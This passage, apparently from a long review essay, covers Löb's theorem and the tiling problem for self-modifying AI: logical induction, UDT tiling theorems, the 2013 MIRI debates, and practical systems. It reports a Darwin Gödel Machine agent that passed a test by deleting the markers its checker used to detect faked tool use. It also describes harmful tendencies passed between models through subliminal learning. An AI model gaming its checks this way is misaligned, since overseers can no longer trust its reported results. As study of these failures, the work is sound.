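Ahrenbach removes positive introspection, the counterpart of D3, and negative introspection, the rule that an agent who doesn't believe something believes that it doesn't. One of his logics instead has a weaker rule that if an agent believes something, it must consider it possible that it *knows* it. An agent can then believe "if I believe p, then p is true" without already believing p, which Löb's theorem would otherwise prevent. But the agent can also have beliefs that it doesn't believe it has, which could be a serious drawback if it is supposed to examine its own reasoning before rewriting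 it.

Ahrenbach's logics also cover knowledge, and there the repair doesn't prevent a contradiction. They keep the rule that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that it knows every theorem. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "the agent doesn't know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Hence the agent doesn't know L, which makes L true. This proves L as a theorem, so the agent knows L, which is a contradiction. The argument is a form of the paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, and it doesn't use introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences, so these logics would also have to drop one of the two rules about knowledge.

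An agent that acts only on proof also cannot choose to drop D3. For PA and similar systems, D3 is a theorem about proofs, and dropping it requires weakening the arithmetic.

### An attempt to implement self-trust

Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar tried to put a version of parametric polymorphism into a working proof assistant. They described the first stage in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. HOL is a family of proof assistants for higher-order logic, in which formulas can refer to functions and sets as well as numbers.

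In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers, including this one. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reproduces some of the reviews with replies. An outside reviewer pointed out that the paper implements a principle of self-trust but never applies it to a program that updates itself. The paper also seemed to lack a proof checker inside HOL, which such an application would need. The reviewer found it hard to predict how far the methods would go in practice and called the project high-risk and high-reward.

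Soares agreed, saying that MIRI had no plans to build practical AI out of theorem provers and wanted to encourage better tools for verifying systems that change. Another reviewer suggested easier ways to avoid the obstacle, such as adding soundness axioms for any finite number of generations, or letting an agent improve one component at a time. Soares replied that adding axioms would work in a sense but leave the underlying problem unsolved, and that MIRI had tried improving one component at a time and found that it didn't help.

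The next stage was to implement the idea in Botworld, a simulated world simple enough for researchers to check every detail. In an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-trust in HOL had turned out to be a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype agent would require, but the project did not produce a working agent that approves its own successors.

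### How the approaches compare

The table compares the surviving approaches with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements. Weaver proved that no consistent system with PA's strength can have coherent general beliefs in their sense, so the entries in that column describe partial substitutes.

| Approach | Unending tiling | Coherent general beliefs | Trust on reflection | Equal trust in an outside copy |
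|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's guarded sequence | Yes, but the agents believe that ZF is inconsistent | Only about what the next system proves | Only for proofs in the next system | No, only in an agent that uses the next system |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | Yes, for goals about what never happens | Only about what the next system proves, for the same kind of goal | Only for proofs in the next system, for the same kind of goal | No, only in an agent that uses the next system |
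| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for κ steps | Only if κ > 0 | Only if κ > 0, and for one step fewer | Only if κ > 0, and for one step fewer |
| Weaver's logic of warrants | Only with an endless descending sequence of unknown numbers | Yes, as permission to act | Yes, as permission to act | Yes, for one act at a time |
| Willard's systems | No construction | Not shown | Only that the system won't prove a contradiction | Not shown |
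| Ahrenbach's logics | No construction | Can't express "for every number" | Possible for belief, but not guaranteed | Not addressed |

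## Does the obstacle remain when reasoning is probabilistic?

An agent that weighs probabilities can accept a small risk that its successor will make a mistake, while an agent that acts only on proof has to rule out every mistake. Suppose the parent in the register task is 99.9% sure that its successor will write a correct pair. With a reward of 20 dollars and a penalty of 1000, building the successor is worth 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 1000 = 18.98 dollars on average, which is better than doing nothing.

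Small risks still add up over many rewrites, but if the first rewrite carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however many rewrites there are. So approximate trust in itself could be enough for a probabilistic agent, as long as the risk shrinks fast enough from one rewrite to the next.

The proof of Löb's theorem also fails if □φ means "φ has a probability of at least 99%". D2 would then require ψ to have a probability of at least 99% whenever φ → ψ and φ both do. But ψ may have a probability of only 98%, because the two 1% risks can add up. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Demski and colleagues note that he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles.

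### "My probability is below 0.3"

An agent that trusts its own probabilities must be able to refer to them, and self-reference could bring back the old paradoxes. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula for "true" in the language of arithmetic. In MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can nevertheless contain a symbol for its own "subjective probability".

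Their system gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ). The axioms of some theory, such as set theory, get probability 1. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the other probabilities by spreading a total weight of 1 over the structures that satisfy the axioms. P(φ) is the weight of the structures in which φ is true.

The language has its own symbol for P, so "P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.3" is a sentence too, with a probability of its own. Ideally, P(φ) would lie between a and b *if and only if* the system were certain of the sentence "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b", meaning that it gave that sentence probability 1. No system can manage this. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence Z that amounts to "my probability is below 1":

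Z ↔ P(⌜Z⌝) < 1

If P(Z) were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of Z, so P(Z) would be 1. P(Z) must therefore be 1. But then the system is certain of Z, and so certain that P(⌜Z⌝) is below 1. By the other half of the requirement, P(Z) is below 1, which is a contradiction.

The four researchers kept only the first half. Their reflection principle is that, for all fractions a and b:

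If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Now take a sentence Q that amounts to "my probability is below 0.3":

Q ↔ P(⌜Q⌝) < 0.3

- Suppose P(Q) is 0.1. By the principle, the system is certain that P(⌜Q⌝) is below 0.3. That is what Q amounts to, so P(Q) would have to be 1.
- Suppose P(Q) is 0.5. The system is then certain that P(⌜Q⌝) is above 0.3, so P(Q) would have to be 0.
- Suppose P(Q) is exactly 0.3. The system is certain that P(⌜Q⌝) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on. But the principle doesn't make it certain on which side of 0.3 the value falls, so it can give 30% to "below 0.3".

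Only the last case is consistent. Seen from outside the system, Q is false, since 0.3 is not below 0.3. Within the system, in structures with 30% of the weight, P(⌜Q⌝) is *infinitesimally* below 0.3, meaning that the gap is smaller than any ordinary fraction. Such gaps are possible in structures with elements beyond the ordinary numbers, since 1 divided by such an element is smaller than every ordinary fraction.

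The sentence Z shows how the system avoids Löb's argument. P(Z) is 1, yet the system is certain that P(⌜Z⌝) is below 1. If we read □ as "has probability 1", this violates D1, the rule that takes us from φ to □φ.

### Why this did not give a tiling agent

The system can know any of its probabilities to as many decimal places as we like. It obeys the reflection principle but can't be certain of it. To see why, recall that we used the principle and the ordinary laws of probability to work out, from outside the system, that P(Z) is 1. A system that was certain of both could repeat the argument and become certain that P(⌜Z⌝) is 1. But that would make Z false, so the system would have to give Z probability 0 rather than 1. A parent that wanted to approve a successor with the same design would therefore lack a general guarantee of the successor's self-knowledge, much as a parent that uses PA lacks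 a guarantee of PA's soundness.

Trust also requires more than self-knowledge. The parent needs to infer "this act is probably safe" from "my successor thinks this act is probably safe". That kind of inference fails for the sentence Q. Given that P(⌜Q⌝) is at least 0.3, Q is false, so its conditional probability is 0, whereas trust would require it to be at least 0.3.

Besides, nobody could run the system. The proof that it exists uses a fixed-point theorem. For each assignment of probabilities, the proof collects all the assignments that give probability 1 to the true facts about the first one, then shows that some assignment belongs to its own collection. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, that this doesn't show how to compute the probabilities.

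Researchers at MIRI later developed reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let agents use probabilities to reason about other agents like themselves. Demski explains the drawback in *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of a research project on tiling. The devices let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, so an agent can predict its successor in detail. Predicting the successor this way makes it easy to trust but violates the Vingean principle.

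### A market in mathematical claims

A more realistic agent has to be uncertain about the results of calculations it hasn't finished. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms, and a perfectly coherent reasoner has to be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces perfect coherence with a weaker standard, based on an imagined market with a share for every sentence. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. As trading goes on, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader who uses a reasonably fast program and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time by trading at its prices.

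Suppose the market always charges 20 cents for shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7". About a tenth of these claims are true, so a trader who keeps selling the shares pays out an average of 10 cents per share and keeps the other 10. These profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor has to learn to charge about 10 cents. It can do this long before anyone has calculated the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. They stress that it is impractical, because it wastes computing resources and most of its good properties appear only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes.

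### Trusting tomorrow's prices

Suppose a share costs 40 cents today, but the market's own estimate of next year's price is 60 cents. A trader could buy now and sell later, and if the market kept making this mistake, the profits would be unlimited. So over time, a logical inductor's current probabilities come to agree with its current estimates of its later probabilities.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a self-trust theorem. Roughly, if the inductor assumes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, then under that assumption it now gives φ a probability of at least about 95%. The 2013 system lacked this step from "my later self believes it" to "it is probably true".

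The sentence Q seems to threaten this theorem too. The claim "on a certain later day, my price will be below 30 cents" shows why. If the price on that day is 30 cents or more, the claim is false, so its probability on that assumption is 0. The theorem avoids the problem by blurring the cutoff. With a blur of one cent, a later price of 30 cents gets no weight, a price of 31 cents gets full weight, and prices in between get proportional weight. Traders push the claim's price very close to 30 cents, because at 25 cents the claim would be true and therefore a bargain, while at 40 cents it would be false and therefore worthless. The cases that cause trouble therefore get almost no weight. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the inductor only "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs.

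Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of trust. The theorem applies when a system proves an exact statement, "if φ is provable, then φ", and the inductor never has to prove that its later beliefs are true. Its self-trust is an approximate relation between its prices, and the error disappears only in the limit.

Its trust in PA is limited in a similar way. An inductor based on PA comes to assign high probability to the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 below a certain length, and that length can grow enormously from day to day. But the probability it assigns to PA having no such proof *of any length* never approaches 100%, because PA doesn't prove that claim. This may be enough for an agent that can accept a limited amount of risk.

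### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

A logical inductor learns from its record of successes and failures. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is instead about judging a claim from arguments that fall short of proof. Its main example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we know nothing about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, we can treat them as independent. The chance that both hold is then about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and infinitely many in total.

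The same argument applied to x and x + 1 predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes. We have to withdraw that prediction once we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes.

A *heuristic estimator* would be a program that takes a claim and a set of such arguments and gives a best guess. A proof checker can stop at the first valid proof because no later argument can overturn it, but an estimator has to be able to revise its guess when given new arguments. Christiano and colleagues think such an estimator may be able to trust itself.

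Probabilistic reasoning does seem to leave room for self-trust. A proof system that accepted "whatever I prove is true" would have to accept every consequence, and Löb's theorem shows that these include contradictions. An estimator could treat the same principle as a default with exceptions. If a Löb-style argument supported "Santa Claus exists", someone could offer the matching argument for "Santa Claus does not exist", and the estimator could discount both. No one knows whether any estimator can do this and still judge well elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues list six basic properties that an estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

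### From trusted beliefs to trusted actions

Logical induction offers self-trust, and a computer could in principle carry it out, so it looked like a good foundation for a tiling agent. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions one limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat that is based on logical induction. Going further has proved hard, mostly for reasons that have little to do with Löb's theorem.

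A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements but doesn't make decisions. Its guarantees also concern mistakes that repeat forever. A trader who profits from one terrible misjudgement still makes only a limited profit, so the criterion allows the misjudgement. But one bad rewrite may ruin an agent. Demski and colleagues add that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because most of the consequences are always still to come.

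The agent also needs a rule for choosing acts, and many such rules give it a reason to replace them. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay on heads has an expected gain of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars. After seeing heads, paying only loses the agent 10 dollars, so an agent that follows one of the standard decision theories would refuse. Before the flip, that agent would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it would pay.

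Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for rewriting. A UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance, judged by its original beliefs, so it pays the 10 dollars.

UDT and logical induction are hard to combine. A logical inductor's original beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet done enough computation to refine them, so commitments based on them would be close to arbitrary. Planning in advance also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own possible future states of belief. This is difficult because a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences on any given day, and a sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. Eisenstat found a way around this second problem. Demski and Martín Soto built a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and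 colleagues call it "not a very good one", and it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

*Understanding Trust*, the 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues, sets logical induction aside at first and proves tiling theorems for UDT agents with ordinary probabilities. In the paper's sense, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to change what that later self will do.

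Their first theorem covers a version of UDT that chooses its entire plan at once, with a response to every possible observation. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend on the agent's behaviour and not on how its code produces it. Any plan that involves rewriting then has an equally good counterpart that leads to the same behaviour without rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But a powerful agent could not settle all its later choices in advance.

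Dai's original version chooses one response at a time, and can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and is told that it is choosing for the second time. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, red is the better bet, although choosing green both times would pay more. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself.

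The paper's main theorem concerns this version, in situations without such traps. It goes roughly as follows, with an assumption at nearly every step:

1. A rewrite fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further rewrite. By a fairness assumption, forcing a response is worth exactly as much as giving it freely.
2. The best response to that observation is worth at least as much as the forced one.
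3. The agent values "I will give the best response" at least as highly as it values that best response itself.
4. The response that looks best on its own is also best in combination with the agent's present choice.
5. The agent knows that it will give whichever response looks best. So by steps 1 to 4, rewriting itself is no better than leaving itself alone.

The theorem respects the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't have to know which response it will give. The argument also never appeals to the soundness of a formal system. The weak point is step 3. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and say it almost violates the principle. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, which bring back the self-reference problems that the 2013 system was meant to solve.

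*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated manuscript, tries to repair step 3. If the agent's estimate in that step is too low by at most ε, the error doesn't grow in the rest of the argument, so the agent prefers rewriting itself by at most ε. The manuscript argues that, under further assumptions, the agent can learn to make this error vanish *on average* over time. To do this, the agent either needs certain facts about how its choices interact or has to keep trying every combination of choices, though less and less often. This protection is weaker than it may sound, because the average can go to zero while the agent still occasionally has a strong preference for rewriting itself.

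Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (September 2025), no longer treats rewriting as a special kind of act that always works. Instead, the agent assigns every act some chance of disrupting its computation. In the *understanding trust project update* of January 2026, Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reported having "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling" because probabilistic results could be strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Demski also wrote that no one else who had worked on tiling seemed to be continuing.

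### When should one learner trust another?

In 2026 Demski moved away from trying to perfect decision theory. He defends UDT in his February essay *coherent care*, but admits that someone has to supply the original beliefs by which a UDT agent judges its commitments. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to understand trust between humans and AI, who may not even divide the world into the same concepts.

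According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for researchers who want Demski as a mentor, the plan is now to use one logical inductor to represent the progress of human science and philosophy and another to represent the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

The definition of trust comes from philosophy. *Deference Done Better* (2021) starts from the problem that the most popular principles of trust become inconsistent when applied to the many experts who are modest, meaning that they are not certain they deserve to be trusted. The paper proposes that trusting an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. An expert can meet this standard without being certain of its own reliability, and no logical inductor could have that certainty.

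*what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post, describes an attempt with Anson Berns to extend this definition to logical inductors. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematics and checked it in Lean. The proofs are only as useful as the statements they prove, and several times the collaborators found a big gap between the model's description of a result and the statement it had written in Lean. The post also lists limitations of the trust model, which uses a decision theory that UDT's supporters reject and ignores self-fulfilling predictions. The trust model also covers only whether the AI's training gives it the right target, not whether the trained system will pursue that target.

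## Does the obstacle matter for the AI systems being built?

AI companies in 2026 don't ask a model for a formal proof that its successor will act well, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop them from building the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff never claimed that it would. Since 2013, people have argued about whether a problem about proof was a good place to start working toward AI that can safely change itself.

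### A first problem, not a barrier

A reader of the 2013 draft asked why its model of self-modification should resemble any AI people would build. The reply, in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, was that the authors were not claiming that the obstacle would block AI, that the model would be a good design for an actual AI, or that a realistic agent would be the same model scaled up with some probabilities attached. They wanted to start on a hard question, how a decision rule can survive repeated rewriting, by inventing a simple case in which they could see exactly what goes wrong. Another reply conceded that the obstacle might be a shallow problem to work on directly, and that people who manage to build a safe AI might deal with it along the way.

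The announcement made one bolder claim, that anyone who can't solve problems as simple as the paper's must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. One commenter thought this too strong and suggested that studying how reasoning about one's own reasoning works in general might be more productive.

Others doubted that the difficulty would ever come up. One pointed out that nearly all learning is a kind of self-modification, so AI programs were already modifying themselves. When someone asked for a plausible case in which an agent would fail, a defender of the work suggested offering it 10 dollars to destroy itself. An agent that can't establish that its later decisions will be good has no proven reason to keep existing, so it accepts. The agents that quit the game with the "Explode" option make the same mistake. The defender granted that real agents won't use logic so naively,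 but argued that probabilities only soften the impossibility proofs, and that nobody had yet shown self-trust to be possible. That was fair in 2013, but logical induction and the tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues have since filled part of the gap.

### Steinhardt's proposal and Fallenstein's reply

The most detailed exchange was in November 2013 under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. Muehlhauser argued that theoretical discoveries often come much later than they could, and counted MIRI's results among those that were easy to find. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, replied that MIRI had misunderstood the context of its own research, and used Löb's theorem as his main example.

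Steinhardt wrote that people predict their own future behaviour fairly well, and that nobody had explained why AI should find it harder. Engineers also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no program can decide for *every* program whether it will ever stop. They can do this because they accept a checker that may reject some good programs but never passes a bad one.

Paul Christiano replied that nobody had formalized reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Fallenstein thought the comparison with program checking missed the point, and Steinhardt responded with a concrete scheme.

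In this scheme, a program X has a function, chooseAction, that picks its acts, and X is considering a replacement, chooseAction2. Before switching, X has to verify that the replacement eventually does better and goes on doing better:

There is an N such that, for every n > N, utility₂(n) > utility(n)

Here utility(n) is X's score at step n with the old function, and utility₂(n) is its score with the new one. X probably can't check this for every possible replacement, but it chooses the replacement, so it can stick to ones that are easy to check. For example, it can divide all the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, and draw an arrow from one group to another if *any* state in the first could lead to *any* state in the second. The diagram may contain paths the program would never take, but it contains every path the program would take. Because the diagram is finite, a computer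 can check all of it, and if no path leads to trouble, the program never gets into trouble.

More generally, Steinhardt added, X could demand a proof of safety with every proposed change. It would then reject some safe changes that can't be proved safe, but that didn't seem much of a loss.

Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work begins with the demand for a proof. The worry was that X can't approve the rewrites that matter most, which produce a smarter successor that will go on to make its own rewrites, not that X would miss a few odd ones. She also asked why Steinhardt believed the scheme was safe. Presumably he believed it because X accepts only changes that come with a proof of safety, and a change with such a proof is safe. If that is a good enough reason for a person to build X, X ought to be able to use it too.

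She argued that somebody in the chain has to reason like this. X's millionth descendant will be built by a machine far smarter than any human, on principles that neither we nor X understand, so nobody can diagram its states in advance. One can only argue that it will be safe because its builder builds only safe machines, that the builder does so because its own builder made it that way, and so on back to X.

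Steinhardt wasn't convinced that he would reason this way. He found the argument very abstract, and every concrete example he could think of, from AI and program verification, counted against it. Fallenstein said she could offer toy agents that demonstrably fail, but not a realistic one, because nobody could write down a realistic general AI of any kind.

Fallenstein clarified their disagreement with a thought experiment in which a computer runs a complete emulation of Steinhardt's brain, and the emulation tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. She expected it to end up broken or with very different values, or to stop because it realised that careful human reasoning couldn't make it sure enough of each step. She thought ordinary human reasoning was too unreliable for this task, though she did not think Löb's theorem applies to it. Formal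 proof was the only method she knew of that might be reliable enough.

Steinhardt thought, with some hedging, that some way of reasoning closer to ours probably avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem and is still safe enough. Fallenstein considered this possible but not very likely. She said a convincing case for the emulation's survival would move her towards his view.

Another participant in the thread asked whether a cautious safety module would refuse to replace a slow sorting method with a faster one. It wouldn't have to, because two correct sorting methods give the same output, and the module can prove this without assuming that any system's reasoning is sound. Much useful self-improvement is of this kind, and the obstacle doesn't affect it.

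### How small does each risk have to be?

Fallenstein based her demand for near-certainty on a calculation she gave in MIRI's August 2013 interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. For an AI to have a 99% chance of keeping its original goals through a billion rewrites, it is enough that each rewrite has less than a 1 in 100 billion chance of going wrong.

Testing can't establish a figure like that. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, then by the usual statistical rule we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. We would need about 300 billion tests, and they would have to resemble the situation we care about. As Fallenstein said, nobody can simulate what an AI will do once it is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system.

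Fallenstein expected a real AI to prove theorems only about how its own code behaves on ideal hardware. It would use probabilities for everything else, including whether its acts have good results and the chance that a cosmic ray hits a transistor. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly. Fallenstein thought that future AI would be much better at it than people are, and wouldn't get bored. She seems to have been right about this, since language models now write substantial computer-checked proofs, including most of the mathematics in Demski's recent work on trust. But nobody knows how to state "this neural network will act well" precisely enough to prove it.

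Steinhardt's first choice of tool was a martingale, a quantity that moves at random but on average stays where it is, like a gambler's money in a fair game. For example, each version of an AI could have a danger score that is never negative and reaches 1 if the AI loses its original goals. If the first version scores 0.01 and no rewrite raises the score *on average*, the chance that the score ever reaches 1 is at most 1%, however many rewrites there are.

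For example, suppose each rewrite either doubles the score or sets it to 0 for good, with equal probability. To get past 1, the score has to double seven times in a row, which has a 1 in 128 chance, or about 0.8%. A single rewrite can be quite dangerous here, but the danger is limited to a few unlucky histories and doesn't keep adding up across all of them.

Fallenstein agreed that this is more flexible than a fixed limit on every step, but thought the AI would still need extreme confidence about most of its rewrites. It is also unclear how anyone would know that the score never rises on average, including at rewrites by successors that don't exist yet. This is another general claim about a successor's judgement, but Löb's theorem doesn't rule out evidence for it, because that evidence doesn't have to be a proof that some formal system is sound.

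### Amodei's question

On 27 October 2013, a week before Muehlhauser's post appeared, Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to question MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and an edited transcript.

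Everyone agreed that a general AI would be far harder to predict than a Mars rover. Amodei asked whether researchers should therefore try harder to get formal guarantees or move away from them and think in statistical terms. Steinhardt favored statistical methods because he thought they can be very robust and that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI.

Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee to deliver only what it states. If a thousand draws from a well-mixed barrel are all good, the next one probably is too, but an AI that has just become superintelligent is not another draw from the same barrel. In the transcript MIRI published, his example is an AI that wants people to smile and at first can get smiles only by making people happy. It does well in 10,000 trials, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly and covers everything with them.

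Steinhardt and Amodei found this hard to believe, because an AI with such a crude goal seemed to them too badly made to get that far. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but the programmers would have misunderstood the AI. Events tend to expose a system's false beliefs, but nothing comparable exposes a wrong goal.

He argued for something like proof only in the part of the AI that decides on rewrites, so that each rewrite would not bring a new, independent chance of error. Components that only supply information, such as vision, could be statistical. One might prove, for example, that a rewrite can be *expected* to improve the AI's probabilistic reasoning.

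Amodei also suggested that many dangerous AIs might fail for ordinary reasons before doing much harm, because safety and competence are correlated. Yudkowsky agreed that safety requires competence, but thought an AI could be competent without being safe.

Karnofsky expected many of these problems to become easier with better AI tools, while Yudkowsky feared that by then there might be no time left. Those tools have arrived, and Steinhardt's forecast about logic has also held up well, since statistical learning produced today's capable systems. But that doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection to testing, which concerned how a system behaves in conditions its tests didn't cover.

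### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which needs a proof before it rewrites any part of itself, even the part that searches for proofs.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting and dropped the proofs, on the grounds that in practice nobody can prove most changes to be beneficial. Their system improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The language model stays fixed, and the agent changes the code around it, including its tools and its way of working. Each round goes like this:

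1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have had few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of the agent's attempts at programming tasks and suggests an improvement, and the agent edits its own code accordingly.
3. The system tests the new version on up to 200 programming tasks.
4. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

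After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun producing several solutions and choosing among them. Some ancestors of the best agent did worse than their parents, so a rule that required every rewrite to be an improvement would have ended that line of descent.

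The obstacle doesn't arise here because the system builds each new version and then tests it, so it never has to establish that whatever its agents approve is good. The old versions also stay in the archive, so a bad rewrite does little harm. The parent in the 2013 model, by contrast, had to approve a successor that would act on its own, possibly after the parent was gone.

But an agent can score well on a test without doing what the test is meant to check. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to get agents to stop pretending they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on to detect the pretence. The researchers found out by reading its code changes. A system that kept whichever agent scored best, without anyone reading the changes, would have kept this one.

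### How companies approve a new model

The AI companies also build first and test afterwards, on a much larger scale. Before they release a model, they test it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. They monitor models in use, and some write safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A safety case concludes that serious harm is unlikely, given certain tests and precautions. Löb's theorem doesn't limit such arguments, because they don't try to prove the soundness of the system they are written in. But each new model needs new tests and a new argument, so safety cases don't provide what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, a single assurance that covers every later generation.

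Checking the training data may not reveal a flaw that one model passes on to the next. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, which started from the same base model and trained on those lists, came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations.

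### Self-reference that nobody built in

One reader of the 2013 draft wondered whether the obstacle was about safety. The reader reasoned that any agent that plans has to predict its own later choices, so perhaps every capable AI would have to solve the problem. The reply in the thread was that evolution had produced creatures that plan without making them extremely reliable, so a capable AI might not need a solution either.

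Language models are evidence for this. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, observes that AI now outperforms most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, and that nobody had to build in anything about self-reference to achieve this. Models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they learned to discuss everything else. Aaronson, a computer scientist, got the idea that self-reference was essential from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when young, but now thinks it should be discarded, as geocentrism was.

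He adds that the most famous uses of self-reference in logic and computer science were to prove negative results, such as that no algorithm solves the halting problem. Engineers didn't need that proof to build computers. Löb's theorem is also a negative result, so it probably matters less for building a capable AI than for knowing which guarantees about the AI are unattainable.

### Errors that build up

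The best reason to still care about the 2013 problem is Yudkowsky's original one, that small risks add up over many rewrites. For now, people examine each new generation of models, and there are only a few a year. If AI takes over more of the design and testing, the generations will come faster, and a flawed model could affect both its successor and the tests meant to catch the flaw. A proof that covered all later generations would remove this risk if its axioms were true and it proved the right statement. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problems they found in a logical model also matter outside it.

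However, Löb's theorem is far from the main difficulty. Anyone who wanted such a proof for a present-day model would first need an exact definition of acting well and a usable account of how billions of learned numbers produce behaviour, and nobody has either. An agent that had both could instead settle for a small risk that shrinks with each rewrite, which the theorem allows. And while people or separate AI systems check each successor from outside, the old model doesn't have to trust its own reasoning in the new one. Demski, who kept working on tiling longer than most, has given up the Löbian version.

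The case that the obstacle doesn't matter for these systems seems stronger. Accumulating error is a serious problem, but Löb's theorem doesn't cause it, and the companies would face it even if every formal system could prove its own soundness. The theorem obstructs one possible remedy, which nobody can try yet.

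## Why is the theorem hard to explain?

Nobody seems to have studied how people learn Löb's theorem. Researchers have studied how students handle "if … then" statements, and some logicians have written about teaching Gödel's theorems, but the most direct evidence is the questions and mistakes in readers' comments on online explanations. These readers chose to comment, so their mistakes show where people go wrong but not how often.

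Löb's theorem is hard to explain partly because readers need to learn a lot of logic first. Dowek (2023) argues in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* that students who are new to formal logic can't reach Löb's theorem in a few weeks. He would teach Gödel's first theorem in the third year of university and leave the derivability conditions, Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem for the fourth. This is his judgement as a teacher, and he gives no data on students. Even people who have learned the definitions misread the theorem.

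### "If it is proved, it is true"

English uses nearly the same words for a fact about PA, a theorem of PA and a rule that PA obeys:

| Claim | In symbols | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
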